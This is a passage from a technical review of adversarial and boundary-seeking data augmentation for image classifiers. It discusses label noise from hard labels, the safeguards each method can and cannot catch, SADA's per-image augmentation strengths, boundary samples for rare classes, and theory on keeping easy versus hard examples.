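so that its boundary lies at $x = b$. If the label puts weight $q$ on 4 and $1-q$ on 9, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to $b$ is $2(p - q)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a 4. A sample on the classifier's boundary has $p = 0.5$. With the hard label 4, $q$ is 1 and the gradient is −1, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the boundary by 0.1 toward the 9s. With a soft label divided equally between the classes, the gradient is zero.

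| Classifier's boundary before the step | What people see there | After a step with the hard label 4 | After a step with the equal soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Mostly a 4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 0 | Either | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Mostly a 9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The hard label helps when the classifier's boundary is too close to the 4s, which is the case all these methods are meant to find. When the boundary is correctly placed at the truly ambiguous point, the hard label moves it to the wrong place. When the boundary is already too far toward the 9s, the hard label makes the error worse. The equal soft label prevents the damage in the last two cases but leaves the error in the first uncorrected.

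Hard labels at an ambiguous point do no harm on average if equally many 9s, warped back to the same point, carry the label 9, because the two pulls cancel. But if three quarters of the samples there come from 4s and nothing else holds the boundary in place, training settles at $p = 0.75$. This requires a margin of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ at $x = 0$, which moves the boundary to about 0.55, into the region that belongs to the 9s.

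*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) treats inherited labels as label noise. If a change to an image lowers the true probability of its original class from 100% to 90%, keeping the hard label is equivalent to mislabelling at least 10% of such images. The paper proves a lower bound on this noise under certain smoothness conditions. For small changes, the bound grows with the size of the change, and it is higher for datasets whose original images were ambiguous.

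To test the idea, they altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, then trained another network on them normally. With changes limited to 16/255, the test error first fell and then rose as training continued, as typically happens with wrong labels. The error did not rise like this for unaltered images or those with random noise of up to 80/255, so the direction of the change mattered more than its size. The evidence for wrong labels is indirect, since nobody relabelled the images.

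Dong and colleagues address this by using an adversarially trained network's predictions as soft labels, partly blended with the original label. They report consistent improvements across several datasets and networks. But like the soft labels in LiBaGS, these labels reproduce the labelling network's errors about where the boundary lies.

### What each safeguard can catch

| Safeguard | Problems it can catch | Problems it can miss |
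|---|---|---|
| Limits on parameters, such as 30 degrees of rotation | Extreme changes, such as upside-down digits | Images that were already close to another class |
| Similarity threshold | Heavy distortion of the whole image | A small stroke that decides the class |
| Class discriminator | Images unlike the real members of the class | Errors that it has not learned to recognise, especially with little data |
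| Protected image region | Erasing or covering the object | A wrong choice of region, or a changed class outside it |
| Soft labels | Overconfident labels on ambiguous images | A wrong boundary in the network that supplies the labels |
| Human checks | Actual changes of class | Rare errors outside the checked sample |

Limits and similarity thresholds cannot be perfect without a distance measure that always puts two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by comparing it with one labelled example of each class. In their example, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by the same $\ell_2$ distance as random noise that a viewer can hardly see.

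Limits on rotations and shifts are still easier to set than limits on pixel changes, because a person can look at a few images and see what a ten-degree rotation does to each class. Tramèr and colleagues also found that adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training made networks agree with people more often on digits that had changed class. The networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

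Standard augmentation can also give an image the wrong label. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label by area, so a large rectangle of background can give most of the label to an object that isn't there. *IPF-RDA* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds, before training, the pixels where small changes are enough to make a network misclassify the image. It then preserves a rectangle around important pixels during augmentation, and for CutMix it divides the label by the importance of the pixels instead of the area. Yang, Yang and colleagues report improvements for many standard augmentations. Preserving these pixels makes the label more likely to be correct, but it also makes the sample easier, because a search for the decision boundary would change those same pixels.

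Human checks are the only safeguard here that doesn't depend on a distance measure or another network. They are too slow for every training step, but an engineer can use them to set the limits beforehand. If people inspect 100 randomly chosen samples at a given strength and none has changed class, the true rate of class changes is probably below 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The engineer has to repeat the check as training continues, since later searches may need larger changes to the samples.

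### Stronger alterations for stable samples

*On-the-Fly Data Augmentation via Gradient-Guided and Sample-Aware Influence Estimation* (Yang, Zong and colleagues, 2025) proposes SADA, which alters some images more strongly than others. SADA measures how much the network's prediction for an image changes between successive passes through the training set, and how much the size of these changes varies over the last few passes. Images with little variation are considered "stable" and are altered strongly. The others are altered mildly so that they keep their meaning while the network is still learning them. SADA chooses the type of alteration at random, without steering it toward a decision boundary.

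The theoretical argument uses an upper bound on the gap between training and test error, which grows with

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \alpha_i s_i^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $\alpha_i$ is image $i$'s sensitivity to augmentation and $s_i$ is the strength of its alteration. On its own, the bound is smallest with no augmentation at all, so the argument needs a fixed total strength to share out. The best strengths are then inversely proportional to the sensitivities. For two images with sensitivities of 1 and 4 and a total strength of 1, strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 give a sum of 0.8, while equal strengths give 1.25.

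| Dataset and network | Baseline | Best other method | SADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.52% | 97.50% | 97.66% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 78.96% | 83.09% | 83.17% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-44 | 74.80% | 76.57% | 80.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 61.38% | 70.16% | 71.15% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | not given | 78.5% | 78.4% |

SADA's 2.14-point gain on CIFAR-10 is over the baseline, not over the best competing method as the paper states. Its lead over the best competitor, TeachAugment, is 0.16 points, about the size of the spread between runs. The 4.2-point lead with ResNet-44 on CIFAR-100 is an outlier. With the three other networks on that dataset, SADA ranged from 0.19 points ahead of the best competitor to 0.41 behind. Its clearest advantage is training speed, which on ImageNet was more than twice that of the method that scored 78.5%.

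These results show that SADA is a competitive form of augmentation, but they are weak evidence for its rule for choosing how strongly to alter each image. The main ablation varies the number of passes and the smoothing of the measurements. A more direct test would assign the same strengths to images at random, or give the strongest alterations to the unstable images. Stable images also aren't necessarily easy. If the network makes the same confident mistake on a mislabelled image in every pass, that image counts as stable and gets a strong alteration.

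### Boundary samples for rare classes

Synthetic boundary samples seem well suited to rare classes, which have too few real images to determine a boundary. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest. They trained a network with a loss that corrects for class frequency, then retrained only its last layer on batches that sampled all classes equally often.

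They then added boundary samples in the feature space that feeds the last layer. For each image, the program picked the wrong class with the highest score, moved the image's features toward typical features of that class, and used five rounds of bisection to look for a point where the true and wrong classes' scores tied. An extra loss pushed the true class's score above the wrong class's at that point. The table gives accuracy over all classes and over rare classes, which have at most 20 training images each.

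| Training of the last layer | All classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 40.73% | 19.91% |
| Retraining without boundary samples | 41.07% | 25.06% |
| With samples toward the highest-scoring wrong class | 40.86% | 20.70% |
| With samples toward a random wrong class (one run) | 40.15% | 26.09% |

The samples generated toward the highest-scoring wrong class cancelled about 85% of what retraining had gained for the rare classes. Terven and colleagues explain that for an image of a rare class, this wrong class is often a common one, so the boundary sample lies close to a region full of images from the common class. Training on it turns the rare class's weight vector toward that region. Because the network fixes the length of these vectors, the rare class may then fit its own images less well.

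The result with random wrong classes fits this explanation, but a single run can't confirm it. Reducing the weight of the boundary loss did not restore the lost accuracy, though this was also tested in only one run. An earlier version failed because it applied a target margin meant for unscaled scores to logits that the network had multiplied by 30. This made the gradients about 30 times too large, and overall accuracy fell from roughly 40% to 24%.

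Other researchers report gains from similar ideas. Terven and colleagues cite Supervised Exploratory Learning and Decision Boundary-aware Generation, whose published accuracies on this dataset are 56.48% and 51.21%. Those systems use different networks and training methods, so it is unclear from these figures how much the boundary samples contributed. The negative result is better controlled, but it covers only one method, which makes samples in feature space without checking that they still belong to the rare class.

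### Easy and hard data by dataset size

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) examines which real images to keep when training on only part of a dataset. Although it doesn't cover making new samples, it gives the clearest theory of when hard examples are useful. In its theoretical model, a linear "teacher" labels random points, and a briefly trained "probe" classifier ranks them by margin. A new classifier then trains on only the points with the smallest margins or only those with the largest.

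When data was plentiful, keeping the hard points gave lower test error than keeping the easy ones. The easy points were better when data was scarce, and keeping the hard ones was then worse than keeping points at random. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy points show roughly where the boundary lies and hard points supply the detail, which helps little until the rough position is known. A ResNet-18 trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 showed the same reversal. On ImageNet, training on the hardest 80% of images was about as good as training on all of them, but only with the best of the ranking methods they tried.

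In the theory, if the probe's boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, which is the true one, discarding more than 76% of the points brings no further gain, even with very large datasets. At 20 degrees, the limit is 54%. For the theory's random points, these angles correspond to error rates of 5.6% and 11%. A fairly accurate probe can therefore still pick many points that are hard for it but give the new classifier little information about the true boundary. All the ranking methods also made class imbalance worse on ImageNet, a milder form of the problem with rare classes, so Sorscher and colleagues had to rebalance the classes.

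Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extend the theory to imperfect labels. They prove that, with abundant data and a nearly perfect ranking, it is best to keep hard examples if the labels are also nearly perfect and easy ones if the labels are poor. Wrong labels do the most damage near the boundary. In their simulations, training on just the hard examples beat training on all the data only when the data were plentiful and the labels were good.

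They tested the switch from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones on ImageNet, using a network both to label the images and to rank them. Keeping the easy examples worked better when that network had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. This agrees with the finding of Sorscher and colleagues, but more training data also improved the network's labels and rankings, so the experiment does not separate the effect of dataset size from that of label quality.

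Selecting only hard examples discards the easy ones, whereas most augmentation methods add hard samples to a training set that still contains the originals. This may be why the gradient search of Fawzi and colleagues improved on random transforms with only 5,000 digits. The warning about scarce data applies more directly to methods that train only on altered images, as the online version of the self-competitive network does in its third step.

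### Conditions that separate gains from failures

The successful methods differ most clearly from the unsuccessful ones in that they keep the label correct while the search makes the image harder. Suzuki's method does this with a teacher network, and AugMax does it as long as it searches only over the weights for mixing mild alterations. Without these restraints, both methods did worse than standard augmentation. Worst-of-10 keeps the label correct by limiting rotation and shift.

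The classifier that guides the search must also already be roughly accurate. If it was trained on few images or poor labels, its boundary may be far from the true one, and samples on it are hard only because the classifier is inaccurate. A large, well-labelled dataset makes the guidance more reliable, but leaves fewer gaps near the boundary for synthetic samples to fill. The guidance probably helps most when the classifier is accurate overall but has a specific weakness that valid images can expose, such as the sensitivity to rotation that Engstrom and colleagues found.

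Moving samples toward the nearest wrong class is safest when the classes have similar numbers of images and the method can produce valid examples between them. In Terven and colleagues' experiment, the classes differed in size. Rahimi and Marcel may have gained more from mixing dissimilar people than similar ones because their method could not produce valid examples between similar people. When either condition fails, choosing the wrong class at random, or in proportion to its predicted probability as Heo and colleagues do, spreads the samples over more boundaries. The only direct test of this for rare classes so far is a single run by Terven and colleagues with random wrong classes.
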